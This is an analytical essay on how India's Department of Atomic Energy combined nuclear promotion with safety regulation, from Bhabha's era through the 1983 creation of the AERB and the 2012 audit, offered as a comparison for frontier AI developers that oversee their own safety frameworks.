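# Promotion and Regulation in One Agency: India's Department of Atomic Energy as a Precedent for AI Developers Overseeing Their Own Safety

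## The bodies that ran Indian atomic energy and the terms of the comparison

India's Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) has run the country's nuclear programme since 1954. Throughout that time, the people who check whether its reactors are safe have reported to its head, directly or through one intermediary. The department's history therefore bears on whether an organisation that builds a dangerous technology can also judge its safety.

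India had 24 operable reactors in December 2025 (World Nuclear News, *India's atomic energy bill tabled in parliament*), but nuclear power supplies only about 3 per cent of the country's electricity (Oak and Budhwar, 2026). The department has laboratories, mines and factories as well as power stations, and Jha, in *India's Department of Atomic Energy*, credits it with the nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998.

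The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model shows them. Each company writes its own framework, its staff run many of the tests, and its executives largely decide whether the company has followed it. Outside evaluators and new laws have begun to limit this control, but the basic arrangement resembles the DAE before 1983, when the people who built a reactor and the people who checked it answered to the same head. The DAE, however, was an arm of the state with a legal monopoly and considerable secrecy, while AI developers are private companies in fierce competition. A failing in the Indian record might therefore come from the monopoly or the secrecy and have little to do with who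 oversaw safety.

### Promotion, regulation and ownership

Promotion means funding, building, running or advocating a technology, and promoters measure their success by how much of it there is. India's target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047 is a purely promotional goal. *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, from World Nuclear News, describes it as the country's long-term objective. Meeting it would take more than eleven times the capacity of 8.78 gigawatts that Oak and Budhwar give for 2024–25.

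Regulation means setting binding safety rules for a technology, authorising its use, inspecting it and enforcing the rules. For example, a regulator decides whether a new reactor may "go critical" (start a self-sustaining chain reaction). A regulator that refuses for good reason has done its job well, even though the country has one fewer working reactor as a result.

Promotion and regulation usually don't conflict. Nobody who builds reactors wants an accident, and the builders usually know the plant better than anyone else. The two can conflict when, for instance, an extra inspection would keep a finished station idle for three months. The promoter would lose three months of electricity, and the regulator would gain some assurance that may turn out to have been unnecessary. If one person is responsible for both, that person decides privately how much delay a given risk justifies, whereas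 two people would have to argue it out, and others might hear the argument.

Ownership is separate from promotion and regulation, but in India it is easy to confuse with them because the state also owned the reactors. Under the law that governed the programme from 1962, only two government companies could run nuclear power stations: the Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL), which has most of them, and BHAVINI, which the government set up for fast breeder reactors. But a state can put the regulator under another minister while still owning the reactors, or sell the reactors without moving the regulator. A law Parliament passed in December 2025 opens reactors to private companies but keeps the DAE as the authority that licenses them, so the owners may change while the promoter and regulator stay the same.

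Separation means placing promotion and regulation in different bodies, whoever the owner is. It comes in degrees. A regulator may have its own staff and building but share a superior with the people it inspects. Or it may have its own superior but exist only by executive order, which the government can change without Parliament's approval. The least separate arrangement is in-house review, where the people who check safety answer to the head of the organisation that builds or runs what they are checking.

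### Who answered to whom

India combined promotion and regulation from the start. The preamble to the *Atomic Energy Act, 1948* provides for the "development and control" of atomic energy. In August 1948 the government set up the first Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inside its Department of Scientific Research, then about two months old.

The programme soon became too large for that arrangement. On 3 August 1954 a presidential order created the Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) and placed it directly under the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. The order also transferred all of the government's atomic business to the new department, including, according to the department's *About DAE*, the functions that the 1948 Act had given to the central government. The department therefore had the power to control atomic energy as well as the job of developing it. In the same year the government founded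 a large laboratory outside Bombay, the Atomic Energy Establishment, Trombay. It took the name Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in 1966, in memory of Homi Bhabha, the physicist who had led the programme.

A government resolution of 1 March 1958 then reconstituted the AEC, this time within the DAE, with full executive and financial powers. The Commission makes nuclear policy and the department carries it out. Under them, BARC does research and NPCIL runs most of the power reactors. The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), which the government created in 1983 to regulate safety, reports to the chairman of the AEC.

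One person led both the commission and the department it appears on paper to supervise, and in the early years that person also led other institutions. On 24 March 1958 Nehru told the Lok Sabha (1958), the lower house of Parliament, that Bhabha was at the same time Secretary of the DAE, chairman of the AEC, director of the Trombay establishment and director of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, a physics institute in Bombay. The Trombay post alone put about 700 scientific and other staff under him.

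Nehru presented these four offices as a problem of workload. He argued that only a scientist who knew the entire field could direct Trombay, so a new Commission member for finance and administration would relieve Bhabha of paperwork. The chairman would still decide important matters of policy. Nehru did not mention safety or the possibility that the offices might conflict.

Yet they could easily conflict. A request from the director of Trombay for a new reactor went to the Secretary of the department for money and to the chairman of the Commission for policy, and Bhabha held all three posts. Sundararajan, Parthasarathy and Sinha (2008), in *Atomic Energy Regulatory Board 25 Years of Safety Regulation*, a history that the AERB itself published, recall that Bhabha made all the decisions on Apsara, India's first research reactor, and sat in on the design reviews. They tell this to his credit,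 and it may well have been good for the reactor. But it also means that only Bhabha had the authority to stop the project, and he was the person most committed to finishing it.

No later head of the programme has held all the posts Bhabha did, but the two central ones became permanently joined. According to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Atomic Energy Commission*, the 1958 resolution makes the Secretary of the DAE, the civil servant who heads the department, chairman of the AEC by virtue of office. The official who must carry out nuclear policy therefore also chairs the body that makes it, and each year recommends most of the Commission's other members for the prime minister's approval.

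The effect is stronger for the regulator. If the AERB's chairman objects to something at one of the department's plants and the Secretary of the DAE disagrees, the regulator's next step is to appeal to the chairman of the AEC, who is the same Secretary. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), concluded in *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012) that having one person in both posts "negates the very essence of institutional separation". The prime minister, who has many other responsibilities, is the first person above the regulator who does not also run the department.

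The Commission's present members include the Cabinet Secretary, the Foreign Secretary and the National Security Advisor, none of whom works for the DAE. It is hard to know from outside how much they restrain the chairman on technical questions about reactors. India Together's *India's Nuclear Prowess*, a hostile article from the late 1990s, said that the chairman could overrule every member except the one for finance. It also said that the same person then chaired NPCIL, and that the heads of NPCIL and BARC had seats on the Commission but the head of the AERB did not. The department's current list of members still includes the director of BARC but not the chairman of the AERB.

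This arrangement is called subordination, meaning that the regulated body outranks its regulator. It differs from capture, the term people often use instead, in which a regulator comes to serve an industry it was free to resist. The AERB may or may not have been captured as well, but it is subordinate even if no one there ever yielded to pressure.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1962

The legal basis for this arrangement was *The Atomic Energy Act, 1962*, which replaced the 1948 law and gave nearly every power over atomic energy to "the Central Government". Section 3 lists the general powers, which include both promotion and regulation. The government may produce and use atomic energy and control radioactive substances to prevent radiation hazards. The next clause allows it to generate electricity from atomic energy and take measures to encourage this.

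The safety powers proper are in three later sections:

- Section 16 allows the government to prohibit anyone from making, holding, using or trading in radioactive substances without its written consent.
- Section 17 allows it to make safety rules for any place where people handle such substances or use radiation equipment. It may send in inspectors, and if someone breaks the rules it may seal the premises and seize the material.
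- Section 23 hands it the enforcement of the Factories Act, India's general law on industrial safety, in its own atomic plants. State governments ordinarily enforce that law.

In these sections "the Central Government" meant, in practice, the DAE. In 1979 the department set up a committee to rethink its safety reviews. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the aim was to let the DAE meet its own obligations under sections 16, 17 and 23. The DAE therefore made the safety rules for its own reactors and authorised the inspectors who visited them. If a plant broke the rules, a prosecution could begin only with a complaint from one of those inspectors.

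The Act bound the government (section 31), so the department's plants were subject to its rules. Breaching a section 17 rule could carry up to five years in prison. But the Act gave nobody outside the central government independent power to apply it. Outsiders also could not easily find out when it needed to be applied, because section 18 let the government restrict information about any existing or planned atomic plant.

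Section 27 allowed the government to direct, by order, that any of its powers "be exercised or discharged also by" an officer or authority subordinate to it, or by a state government. The word "also" meant that the government kept any power it delegated, while the second body could use that power too, on whatever conditions the order set. The government created the AERB under this section, and for that reason the CAG classed it as a subordinate authority with delegated powers. Parliament creates a statutory regulator, by contrast, through an act, and only Parliament can abolish it.

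Section 30 let the government make rules to carry out the Act. The government could therefore hand daily inspection to another body while still writing the rules that the inspectors enforced, and it did. In 2012 the auditors found that the DAE had framed all five sets of nuclear and radiation safety rules then in force. The department replied that it had always consulted the AERB. Parliament had a limited check, because the government had to lay each set of rules before both houses for thirty days, and the houses could amend or annul the rules if both agreed.

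India's arrangement was unusual for how long it lasted. It was not unusual in 1962, since the United States, the best-known case, did not legislate for a separate nuclear regulator until 1974.

### The main dates

The histories that the Department of Atomic Energy and the AERB publish, together with the auditor's chronology and the texts of the laws, give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
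| 1948 | India adopts its first Atomic Energy Act, and the government sets up the first AEC |
| 1954 | The government founds the Trombay establishment and, on 3 August, the DAE |
| 1956 | Apsara, the first research reactor, starts up |
| 1 March 1958 | A government resolution reconstitutes the AEC, with the DAE's Secretary as chairman |
| September 1962 | Parliament passes the Atomic Energy Act, 1962 |
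| 1966 | The Trombay establishment becomes BARC |
| February 1972 | The DAE sets up its Safety Review Committee, an in-house body |
| February 1981 | A DAE committee recommends a regulatory board with a basis in statute |
| 15 November 1983 | The government creates the AERB by an order under section 27 |
| September 1987 | An amendment lets the government run reactors through a company, which makes room for NPCIL |
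| 20 December 2025 | The president assents to a new Act that writes the AERB into statute |

The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act provided for a statutory board almost 45 years after one was recommended. The Act may not yet be in force. Oak and Budhwar write that it came into force with the president's assent, but under the text in the Gazette of India (2025), each provision starts on a date set by a later government notification. The law firm CMS INDUSLAW, in *SHANTI Act 2025 nuclear power projects relevance for private stakeholders*, treats the Act as passed but not yet in force. World Nuclear News reported that in August 2026 the DAE was still asking for public comments on its draft rules and regulations under the Act, with a deadline of 4 September.

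## How safety was checked inside the programme before 1983

The atomic energy programme had people working on safety almost from the beginning. In the mid-1950s, before Trombay had its own laboratories, some of its chemists worked in borrowed rooms on Cadell Road in Bombay. Two of them were making uranium metal there when an explosion spread uranium oxide dust through many of the rooms. E.C. Allardice, the Trombay establishment's Controller, sent a young physicist, S.D. Soman, to assess the damage. Allardice then locked the rooms, gave Soman the keys and ordered that nobody work there until Soman agreed, as Sundararajan and colleagues tell the story in the AERB's history.

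This was in-house review in its simplest form. It was much better than no safety work, because someone competent looked at the hazard and the chemists had to wait for him. But it was not regulation, because an in-house reviewer can stop colleagues and subordinates but has no power over his own superior. Soman's power came from Allardice, who could have asked for the keys back.

From 1963, the programme's Directorate of Radiation Protection at Trombay oversaw the hospitals, factories and research institutes that used radioactive sources. They could handle a source only if they employed someone the directorate had trained, and from 1971 its head had legal power to enforce radiation protection rules. At its own plants, the programme relied on what it called self-regulation, which the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (2025) describes as making the facilities themselves responsible for safety. The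 Department of Atomic Energy's *Radiological Safety* (2005) explains that the work was still on a small scale.

### The first reactors

When design work on the Apsara reactor began in 1955, nobody wrote a formal safety report. The designers of each system used whatever published literature they could find to satisfy themselves that it was safe. The health physicists, who specialise in protecting people from radiation, calculated the shielding. Bhabha, who made the decisions, also asked scientist friends abroad to look over the design. The reactor went critical in 1956 without formal clearance.

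Bhabha took his own precautions. M.S.R. Sarma, who worked on the operating side before moving to regulation, recalled that Bhabha had the operators remove one fuel element from the core whenever they shut Apsara down overnight. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the reactor had every safety feature then required of a research reactor. That may well be true, but the designers left no safety report to check this against.

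CIRUS, a much larger 40-megawatt reactor that India built with Canada, started up in 1960. This time the Canadian authority insisted on a safety report. Seven of its ten chapters described the design. The other three covered emergency and administrative procedures, the consequences of possible accidents, and waste. Reactor operators and health physicists wrote those three together. Bhabha then asked N.G. Stewart, the head of health physics at Dounreay, a British nuclear site, to review the report, and Stewart came to India to give his comments. Finally, A.K. Ganguly, who led health physics at Trombay, took the safety chapters to Canada and got them approved.

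India therefore produced its first formal safety report on a reactor because a partner outside the programme demanded it. *Evolution of health physics, radiation protection and regulatory framework in India* (Kulkarni and Rao, 2022) credits the report to Trombay's health physicists and does not mention the Canadian demand. Both accounts can be right, since Indian staff wrote the report's chapters. But the report did not lead to continuing review while CIRUS was being built. According to *Safety Review of BARC Facilities*, another chapter of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board's history, neither Apsara nor CIRUS had a structured safety review during the project phase.

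In 1962 Bhabha set up a standing reactor safety committee. A.S. Rao, whose group at Trombay included the health physicists, chaired it, and Ganguly was one of the three other members. The committee had three working groups under it, one each for Apsara, CIRUS and a third research reactor called ZERLINA. Anyone with a proposal took it first to the working group for that reactor, which reported to the main committee. Changes to a reactor's control system also went to a specialist committee.

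People who had not made a proposal now had to examine it before it went ahead, but they were sometimes close to the work. V. Surya Rao, another member of the main committee, had worked in the division that operated the reactors before he worked on the CIRUS safety report. Bhabha had created the committee by an office order, so he could presumably have changed or abolished it with another.

### Rules, health physicists and the plutonium plant

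Bhabha had issued his best-known safety instruction two years earlier, on 27 February 1960. It required everyone at Trombay to handle radioactive material so that no harm came to workers or anyone else, and to do so "in an exemplary manner" that other organisations might copy. The Board's later leaders quote it often and with evident pride. Bhabha signed it as director of the establishment it applied to. Most safety requirements at Trombay were office orders of this kind, from the director or the head of a group. Staff had to obey them because their boss had issued them, so their effect depended on the boss's willingness to enforce them.

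The health physicists expanded the instruction into a radiation protection manual, which Bhabha made compulsory at all the nuclear facilities. Sundararajan and colleagues date the manual to 1963, but Kulkarni and Rao, who cite the document itself, give July 1965. Even if the earlier date is right, CIRUS had been running for about three years by then and Apsara for seven.

The programme also posted health physicists to each plant. According to the Department of Atomic Energy, they arrived as early as cold commissioning, the tests run before any radioactive material goes in. They measured radiation, pressed the operators to follow the safety instructions, and often served as secretaries to the committees that investigated accidents and excessive doses. On technical matters they reported to the head of the Health Physics Division, not to the plant manager. This partial separation was useful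 because a manager who disliked a radiation reading was not the technical superior of the person who had taken it. But it did not extend to the top, since the division and the plants both belonged to Trombay, which Bhabha directed.

The gap was larger at the plutonium plant, which dissolved used fuel from CIRUS and extracted the plutonium. Plutonium is highly toxic and can start an accidental chain reaction if too much of it collects in one place. Bhabha had planned the plant since December 1958, and it began operating in mid-1964, but it got a formal safety committee, under Ganguly, only in 1966.

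Sundararajan and colleagues explain that there was little published data on reprocessing, so the programme thought it better to gain some experience before writing a safety report or any rules. This reasoning has some merit, because it is hard to set sensible limits for a kind of plant that nobody in the country has ever run. The designers did consider safety, and Kulkarni and Rao describe health physicists working on the plant's ventilation, air monitors and chain-reaction alarms.

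But a shortage of data is also a good reason to have someone else check a plant before it starts. The programme had learned about the hazards of its first reprocessing plant by running it, and by the time Ganguly's committee submitted its report, a second was already being built at Tarapur.

### Tarapur and the DAE Safety Review Committee

Bhabha died suddenly in January 1966, and in May the government chose another physicist, Vikram Sarabhai, to succeed him as chairman of the AEC. Sarabhai was in charge in 1969, when the American company General Electric had two reactors ready to start at Tarapur, India's first nuclear power station. The country still had no formal system for approving reactor start-ups.

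Sarabhai appointed a committee under Ganguly to review each step of the commissioning and advise him on whether to authorise the next. The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board's *Setting Up of AERB* calls this committee independent. It may have been independent of the team building the station, but several of its members were BARC officers, and Sarabhai made the decision. The committee also had to work quickly, because both reactors went critical within the same month.

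According to Sarma, nobody in India reviewed the station's safety beforehand, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already licensed the reactors. That commission did not yet exist in 1969, so Sarma probably meant its predecessor, the US Atomic Energy Commission. Relying on an American judgement of an American design was understandable, but that judgement gave little indication of how well Indian staff would run the station for decades afterwards.

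The committee continued to review Tarapur after the station began operating. In February 1972 the department renamed the committee the DAE Safety Review Committee (DAE-SRC) and added the first reactor of the Rajasthan power station to its remit. In December 1975 the department extended that remit to every DAE unit, including the uranium mines and the fuel factories. The DAE-SRC became the programme's highest safety body, above the committees for individual plants. It reported to the chairman of the AEC.

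The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board's *Safety Review of Operating Nuclear Facilities* describes how the enlarged committee worked. The committee first met on 6 January 1976 in Ganguly's office at BARC, and then nearly every month. When it discussed a plant, it invited the plant's managers. By 1978, about nine years after Tarapur started up, it had settled which unusual events a plant must report and in what form. It also set up a computer database of these events and regularly sent every unit a list of recommendations still outstanding.

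The committee's hardest dispute in these years was over radiation doses at Tarapur. Between 1977 and 1979 the station's collective dose, the total for all its workers, reached 5,000 man-rem a year (the rem is an older unit of radiation dose). A few workers exceeded the annual limit of five rem that the International Commission on Radiological Protection then recommended. Defective fuel had made the station more radioactive than it should have been, and workers often had to go in to repair leaking steam generator tubes.

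The DAE-SRC wanted no worker to exceed five rem. The station's managers objected that a limit on each worker would raise the total dose, because they would have to bring in more people, who knew the work less well and might take longer. The objection was reasonable, and people who knew the plant were likely to think of it. The two sides settled on 4.25 rem for each worker and 4,000 man-rem for the station, as a first step towards 1,000.

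The committee had won the argument, but the collective dose did not fall below 1,000 man-rem until the first half of the 1990s. In-house review was not to blame for all of this delay, because the AERB existed for a good part of it. Much of the trouble lay in the fuel and the pipework, which a dose limit could not fix. Still, when doses exceeded an international limit, the committee negotiated a target with the station, which continued to operate.

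The DAE could also move quickly. After the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in March 1979, H.N. Sethna, then Secretary of the DAE, set up a task force in June to re-examine the Tarapur and Rajasthan reactors. The DAE-SRC discussed the task force's report in October. However, the head of the task force also headed BARC's Reactor Operation Division. That same year, the department set up a committee to rethink its safety reviews, which was also to examine the "impediments" that the DAE-SRC faced.

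### The case for in-house review

The people who ran this system thought it had worked well. Their main reason was that the programme employed nearly everyone in India who understood reactors in the 1960s, so an outside regulator would have had to recruit from it or do without expertise. Soman, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1990, said at the board's anniversary celebrations in 2007 that designers and operators know much more about a plant than the regulator, which can only make spot checks.

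On the same occasion, Anil Kakodkar, then chairman of the AEC, told a story about what an experienced insider could do. Engineers at BARC were bitterly divided over the design of Dhruva, a new research reactor. Kakodkar and a colleague, Seshadri, went to persuade Ganguly, who accused them of wanting to brainwash him. But he listened for a couple of hours, then said he wanted to forget everything they had told him and asked each of them, "how confident are you?" Both said they were a hundred per cent confident, and he sent them away.

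Kakodkar meant this story as praise for wise men in a regulatory system, and he added that the safety committees still did their work afterwards. The story does reflect well on Ganguly. But two advocates of a design also got a private hearing with the programme's most respected safety expert before the formal review, so the system's reliability depended on his ability to resist them.

Its defenders also point out that safety staff had access to the chairman of the AEC. Rao, Ganguly and Soman took safety problems to him when they could not settle them at a lower level. A regulator in another ministry might have had to write letters for months to get the same attention. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the safety departments "always functioned as independent units".

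While Sarma was working for the power stations, he went to the chairman two or three times to complain about decisions of the DAE-SRC, once with a written justification. Nothing came of it, and he stopped complaining. On another occasion, the DAE-SRC refused a proposal to cut the radius of the exclusion zone, the area around a power station where nobody may live, to one kilometre. The chairman sent the papers back and told the two sides to agree on a figure. They settled on 1.5 kilometres, close to the mile (1.6 kilometres) that the health physicists had recommended in the early 1960s.

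Finally, Bhabha, the programme's founder, cared about safety and was known to. When the engineers at Tarapur suggested doing without an environmental monitoring laboratory in the early stages, he wrote on the file that if there was no money for the laboratory, "let there be no nuclear power stations in India". An outside regulator could hardly have insisted more strongly, and would probably have taken longer to get the money. The laboratory opened in December 1964, more than four years before the reactors started.

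### How the DAE-SRC stopped Dhruva

Dhruva is the best evidence that in-house reviewers could halt a reactor. Although the AERB already existed when Dhruva went critical on 8 August 1985, the case belongs to the older system because the DAE-SRC was still reviewing the reactor's safety and still answered to the chairman of the AEC.

Dhruva was a 100-megawatt research reactor that BARC had designed and built itself. A committee under Sarma, which reported to the DAE-SRC, went through the design and discussed every clause of the operating limits. The DAE-SRC then gave separate clearances for loading the fuel, adding the heavy water, going critical and producing power, whereas Apsara had started thirty years earlier with no formal clearance. The DAE-SRC also required senior designers who knew Dhruva thoroughly to be present when it first went critical.

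Soon after Dhruva started, aluminium particles and uranium began to appear in the heavy water that cooled it. The coolant flow shook the fuel assemblies so hard that their aluminium cladding wore through and exposed the uranium. The DAE-SRC recommended that BARC suspend operation until it had cleaned the system and modified the fuel.

Engineers found two causes. Each fuel assembly had too much space between it and its guide tube at the bottom, where the coolant came in. The assemblies also had nearly the same natural frequency as the main heat exchangers and their supports, so their vibrations reinforced each other. BARC corrected both faults and removed the particles with a centrifuge and a specially developed resin. The reviewers followed each stage of the work and let the power rise in steps. Dhruva reached its full 100 megawatts in January 1988, almost two and a half years after it first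 went critical.

Sarma adds that some time after the reactor restarted, the safety committee wanted to remove and inspect one fuel element. BARC was reluctant, but the committee persuaded it.

The reviewers did well. They understood a difficult technical problem, recommended an expensive shutdown and kept following the problem after the reactor restarted, even though the state badly wanted Dhruva running as one of the country's sources of plutonium. But BARC had its own reason to stop, because damaged fuel was contaminating its new reactor, and there is no sign that the chairman of the AEC wanted to keep it running. The case therefore shows that in-house reviewers could find a fault and see the repair through, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have stopped a reactor against the chairman's wishes.

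### When the chairman wanted to go ahead

Sarma said that in all his time on both sides, nobody in power had ever overruled the safety body. But in the disputes he described, someone below the chairman wanted a concession and the chairman refused. He was acting as a judge between two parties, which he could not do if he were one of them.

The plutonium plant comes closest to such a case before 1983. Bhabha wanted it, and it started without a safety committee. There is no evidence that anyone objected or that he ignored a warning. But, as with Apsara, nobody else in the programme could have made him wait.

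Bhabha controlled the programme and answered only to the prime minister, an arrangement that was partly his own design. He and Nehru had met on a ship in 1937 and become close friends, according to the physicist M.V. Ramana's history of the programme, which Ghosh quotes in *M V Ramana on the future of nuclear energy in India*. In a note to Nehru of 26 April 1948, Bhabha argued that the atomic programme should work in absolute secrecy and answer directly to the prime minister, according to Open's *The Renaissance Physicist*. He proposed to put it under "a very small and high powered body" of about three people, as quoted in Mukherjee's chronology of Bhabha's life.

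The system had depended heavily on Bhabha, who died in 1966. *Unfriendly guardians* (Ji 2021), which draws on papers from the prime minister's secretariat, finds that Sarabhai's view of the nuclear programme contrasted sharply with Bhabha's, and that Sarabhai's appointment decentralised scientific authority in India. Safety review still became more formal after 1966, with the Tarapur committee, the DAE-SRC and the rules for reporting events, so the system's defenders have the stronger argument on this point.

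Much of the continuity, however, came from Ganguly, who had joined in 1955 and was still leading the DAE-SRC twenty years later. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the good compliance of the early years partly to everyone's extraordinary respect for him. Committees had replaced the programme's reliance on Bhabha, but the programme also relied on another unusual individual, and no future chairman had to take the committees' advice.

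### Secrecy and the programme's own record

Nearly everything known about these arrangements comes from people who worked within them. Soman supplied much of the material for the chapter on the early years in the AERB's history, and he features prominently in it. K.S. Parthasarathy, one of the history's three editors, had worked at BARC and then been the Board's secretary, which he declared as a conflict of interest when he wrote about the Board in *Nuclear And Radiation Safety Regulation In India* for Eurasia Review. Kulkarni works at BARC and Rao at the AERB.

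Their accounts still have value. They record that Apsara had no safety report, that the plutonium plant had no safety committee for two years and that doses at Tarapur were too high. People rarely invent facts that embarrass their own organisation. Their claim that no chairman ever overruled the reviewers is harder to assess, because an official anniversary volume would be unlikely to mention any exceptions.

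Outsiders have had little chance to look for them. Pal Chaudhuri (2012) argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 made the programme so secret that even Parliament struggled to supervise it. A defence research institute in New Delhi has since published some of the political history, including Bhabha's letters and his 1948 note to Nehru, according to Governance Now's *IDSA releases archives of India's nuclear history*.

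In *The Inaccessible Archive*, Ramana (2022) describes decades of trying to estimate how much plutonium India has produced. He needed to know how often CIRUS had shut down and for how long, but those figures were secret. He never applied to see the operating records, because the programme had refused him much less sensitive information. In 2007 he and a colleague, J.Y. Suchitra, used India's freedom of information law to ask two DAE bodies what it would cost to make, transport and reprocess the fuel for a new reactor. Both refused, citing the exemption for security and the strategic and economic interests of the state, and every appeal failed.

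Ramana wanted the shutdown figures to calculate plutonium production. If the same records gave the reason for each shutdown, they would also show how often the safety reviewers had stopped CIRUS and how long the operators had taken to comply.

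## What the 1983 order separated and what it left joined

The four degrees of separation are a regulator's own staff, its own office, its own superior and its own basis in law. The first two are easy to grant because nobody in charge gives up authority. In its first four decades, the AERB got its own staff and eventually its own building, but it had no superior outside the nuclear programme and no basis in statute.

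A regulator's formal independence is its independence as laws and rules define it. It depends largely on who appoints the regulator's head and for how long, who controls its money, whom it reports to and who can reverse its decisions. A regulator may be timid despite strong rules, or act boldly despite weak ones because its chairman is stubborn, but the rules stay in place when a chairman retires.

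### The Meckoni committee

On 23 July 1979, the DAE's Secretary appointed a committee to review the DAE-SRC, and this committee proposed a separate board. Its first chairman, M.D. Karkhanawala, also chaired the DAE-SRC itself, according to the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board. After he died in a car accident, V.N. Meckoni, director of BARC's Chemical Group, took over in February 1980. Meckoni had served on the reactor safety committee that Bhabha set up in 1962.

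The committee led by these two men found no gaps in the DAE-SRC's work, as might be expected, but surprisingly it still recommended a new body. It did so mainly because the department had become more active and more people were using radiation sources elsewhere in the country, and it thought effective regulation would need a separate organisation. The committee also hoped to raise public confidence in nuclear safety. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a board with a legal basis would have brought India into line with international practice. In these accounts, the committee did not argue for separating the people who build reactors from those who judge them.

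The committee reported in February 1981. It wanted the board to be a statutory body under the Atomic Energy Act, even if that required amending the Act. But it also wanted the AEC to set up the board and receive its reports, which it recommended as a way to make the board independent.

Having the board answer to the Commission makes sense if the main threat to a regulator comes from plant managers or the head of a laboratory, because the board would not have to obey them. But it would have no protection from the Secretary of the DAE, who chaired the Commission. A statute would have stopped the Secretary from abolishing the board, but not from overruling it.

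The committee also divided the work between the new board, which would write the safety standards, and the old DAE-SRC, which would enforce them at plants already running. If the board thought the DAE-SRC had been too lenient, it could "take up the matter with AEC".

### The order of 15 November 1983

Almost three years later the government took most of this advice but left out the statute. It issued AERB's *Constitution Order* (1983) in the president's name under section 27 of the 1962 Act. The order's list of functions comes nearly word for word from the Meckoni report. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who was then DAE Secretary, signed the order, which made the board responsible to the Atomic Energy Commission, which he chaired.

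The board could have no more than five members, including a full-time chairman and a full-time secretary. The order set no term length and no grounds for removal. Still, three of the first five members were outsiders. The chairman, A.K. De, had been director of the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, and the other two were a radiation oncologist and the head of a Tata research centre. The remaining members were a former deputy head of the programme's radiation protection directorate and Meckoni, who by then chaired the DAE-SRC.

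On paper the board had wide powers. It was to write safety codes for every stage of a plant's life, set limits on radiation doses and releases, review emergency plans and keep the public informed of major safety issues. Its remit covered installations inside and outside the DAE, with no exemptions. Before a new DAE plant could get permission to start up or operate, the board had to review its final design report, commissioning results and proposed operating limits, and satisfy itself that the plant posed no undue risk. The order did not specify who would grant permission, but it allowed the board to delay a new reactor.

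The board had much less control over a reactor that was already running. It wrote the standards, but the DAE-SRC, an older body inside the DAE, still enforced them at the department's operating plants, where it also reviewed incidents and proposed design changes. If a plant disobeyed a board directive, the DAE-SRC would investigate and, if it saw fit, restrict or suspend the plant and inform the board. In hospitals and factories, the board relied on enforcement help from BARC's Division of Radiological Protection, another older body inside the DAE.

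Anyone who objected to a decision of the board could appeal to the AEC, "whose decision shall be final". The board sent its safety reports and annual report to the AEC's chairman. The DAE supplied administrative support for the board's budget, accounts, staffing and parliamentary business. But the board's chairman received the full financial powers of a head of department, so he could run the office day to day.

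Sundararajan and colleagues print a speech in which De later described his first weeks in the job. Ramanna, who also chaired the governors of De's institute, telephoned him in mid-December 1983 and invited him to lead the board. De knew nothing about regulation but felt he could not say no. When he arrived in January 1984, the AERB consisted of himself and the member-secretary. He learned only then that the DAE-SRC existed and was still operating under the AEC's chairman, and he wondered what was left for his board to do. De got "a rude shock" from Ramanna's view that the DAE-SRC was doing a fine job and the AERB should concentrate on medical and industrial uses of radiation.

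The 1983 order made the board responsible for reviewing new reactors. If De remembered correctly, Ramanna, who headed the department that built the reactors, preferred the board to look at hospitals, and so narrowed its work without amending the order.

De recruited most of his staff from BARC and the nuclear power organisation because he had few other places to look. He tried to teach them that regulating a plant is different from operating one. The board began work at the Old Yacht Club in Bombay, which had been the Commission's head office in the 1950s, and did not move into its own building until August 1996.

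### The 1987 review

In March 1987 Meckoni chaired a second committee, which reported in less than two months. On its advice the DAE-SRC became part of the AERB. The DAE-SRC was later renamed the Safety Review Committee for Operating Plants (SARCOP), and its first chairman under that name was M.S.R. Sarma, who had once complained about its decisions on behalf of the power stations.

This was a substantial change because the AERB could now enforce its standards at running reactors as well as write them, and the department had given up a committee it had controlled for fifteen years. De had put the delay down to human nature, saying that people with power "don't want to give it up easily".

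But the committee had moved to a body that still answered to the AEC, which also continued to decide appeals. The AERB's committees still included members of DAE units, as well as many retired experts and people from universities, industry and other parts of government.

### Article 8 and the 2012 audit

India ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 31 March 2005. Article 8 requires each member country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its nuclear regulator and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

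The word "effective" is a problem because the article does not require a statute, a separate minister or a separate budget, so a government can argue that its regulator is separate enough if it does its job. The AERB argued this in 2012 before Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which was examining the CAG's report on the board. It pointed out that the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), accepts that no regulator can be absolutely independent of the rest of government. The AERB said it was independent in fact, and that the good safety record of India's plants proved it.

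The first point is correct, since every regulator gets its money and legal powers from someone. But Article 8 is about separation from the promoters of nuclear energy, and a regulator can depend on a parliament or a finance ministry without depending on those promoters. The second point is weaker, because a good safety record could equally come from careful operators, sound designs or luck.

The CAG's auditors took a stricter view of what separation required. Their audit covered 2005–06 to 2011–12. In the autumns of 2010 and 2011, they read licences, inspection records, committee minutes and correspondence at the AERB and the DAE. They also looked at emergency planning around three power stations. They compared their findings with Indian law, the AERB's own codes and the IAEA's publications.

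The audit is good evidence about the AERB's powers and whether it followed its procedures. It cannot show whether the board's engineers were right about a particular reactor, because the auditors did not judge the technical quality of the board's safety analysis or the competence of its staff. They also left out BARC's installations, which the AERB no longer regulated by then.

To assess independence, the CAG used four criteria that it took from the IAEA.

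- **Separate functions.** The auditors found no real separation, because one person headed both the DAE and the AEC.
- **Secure terms.** The government appointed the AERB's chairman for three years "or until further orders, whichever is earlier", so it could remove him at any time. It also decided each extension case by case. De served for seven years in all, the next three chairmen for three years each and the two after them for five.
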